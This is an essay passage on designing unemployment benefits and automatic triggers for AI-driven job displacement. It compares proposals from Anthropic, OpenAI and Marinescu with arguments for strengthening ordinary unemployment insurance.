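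| Scenario | Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal economy with a lot of job changes | About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants |
| Disruption like a recession | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have exhausted them, rules to slow displacement |
| Disruption without precedent | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, possibly a universal basic income |

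Anthropic writes that EB's triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and wants extensions to be automatic and uniform across states. But it places these extensions in the second scenario, and a trigger of 10 percent would be very late. National unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, 22 months after the Great Recession began. Anthropic doesn't specify what should happen at 7 percent, or who decides that the country has moved from one scenario to the next. The framework, which Anthropic calls an initial one, is closer to a plan than to a commitment.

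Anthropic also wants governments to watch other signals, such as wages and the share of people who are in the labor force. One of these should be able to trigger benefits by itself. Suppose ten of every 100 people in the labor force are unemployed, and four of them give up looking for work. The unemployment rate falls from 10 percent to 6.25 percent (six out of 96), although nobody has found a job. If AI made work scarce for years, more people would probably give up, and a trigger based only on the unemployment rate would switch off for much the same reason as in Minnesota.

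In the second scenario, Anthropic would support rules that slow the pace at which companies replace workers. As with its safety policy, it wants the rules to bind every company, because a company that slows down alone "simply cedes the market".

In *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI proposes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". The document doesn't name the measure or the thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged many of the company's proposals politically implausible unless AI causes severe disruption. If that's right, Congress might adopt such a trigger only after the disruption it was supposed to anticipate.

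*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes two programs for different futures. "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A "Digital Dividend", paid for by a tax on the digital sector, would give everyone a small sum that the government could increase if jobs became scarce throughout the economy. The dividend counts as a response prepared in advance because the government would already be paying it when jobs became scarce.

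### Does it matter why someone lost a job?

Marinescu's insurance requires someone to decide whether AI caused a job loss. So would the part of Wyden's bill that, Blake reports, could give workers displaced by technology up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. Suppose a company loses a big customer, buys an AI system and lays off 100 people. Nobody can say with any confidence which of them would have kept their jobs without the AI. Asking the employer doesn't help much, because it might blame AI to get its former staff more money, or deny AI's role to avoid bad publicity.

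The United States tried something similar with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticizes OpenAI's ideas for industry-specific aid as a return to that program's restrictive eligibility rules.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance instead. Forecasts of who will lose work to AI have been poor. About a decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, so a subsidy for radiologists would have gone to the wrong people. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favors helping people who lose a job for any reason, and warns that a separate AI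 program could face difficulty whenever Congress had to renew it. The lapses in emergency benefits make that worry realistic.

Critics argue that unemployment insurance is too small for what AI might do. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies. One reader of The Argument's article objected that benefits last about half a year, and that requiring people to keep applying for jobs makes no sense if there are none. A student who graduated into such an economy would get nothing. Wyden's bill partly addresses this with an allowance for people outside the ordinary system, set at $250 a week in the 2025 version.

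These are good reasons for a larger response, but the trigger doesn't need to identify AI as the cause. A lasting loss of work would show up in unemployment and in the number of people who had stopped looking for jobs. A law could therefore add a later stage that depends on how long unemployment stays high. If it stayed above 8.5 percent for two years, for instance, payments could continue with no limit on weeks and no requirement to apply for jobs.
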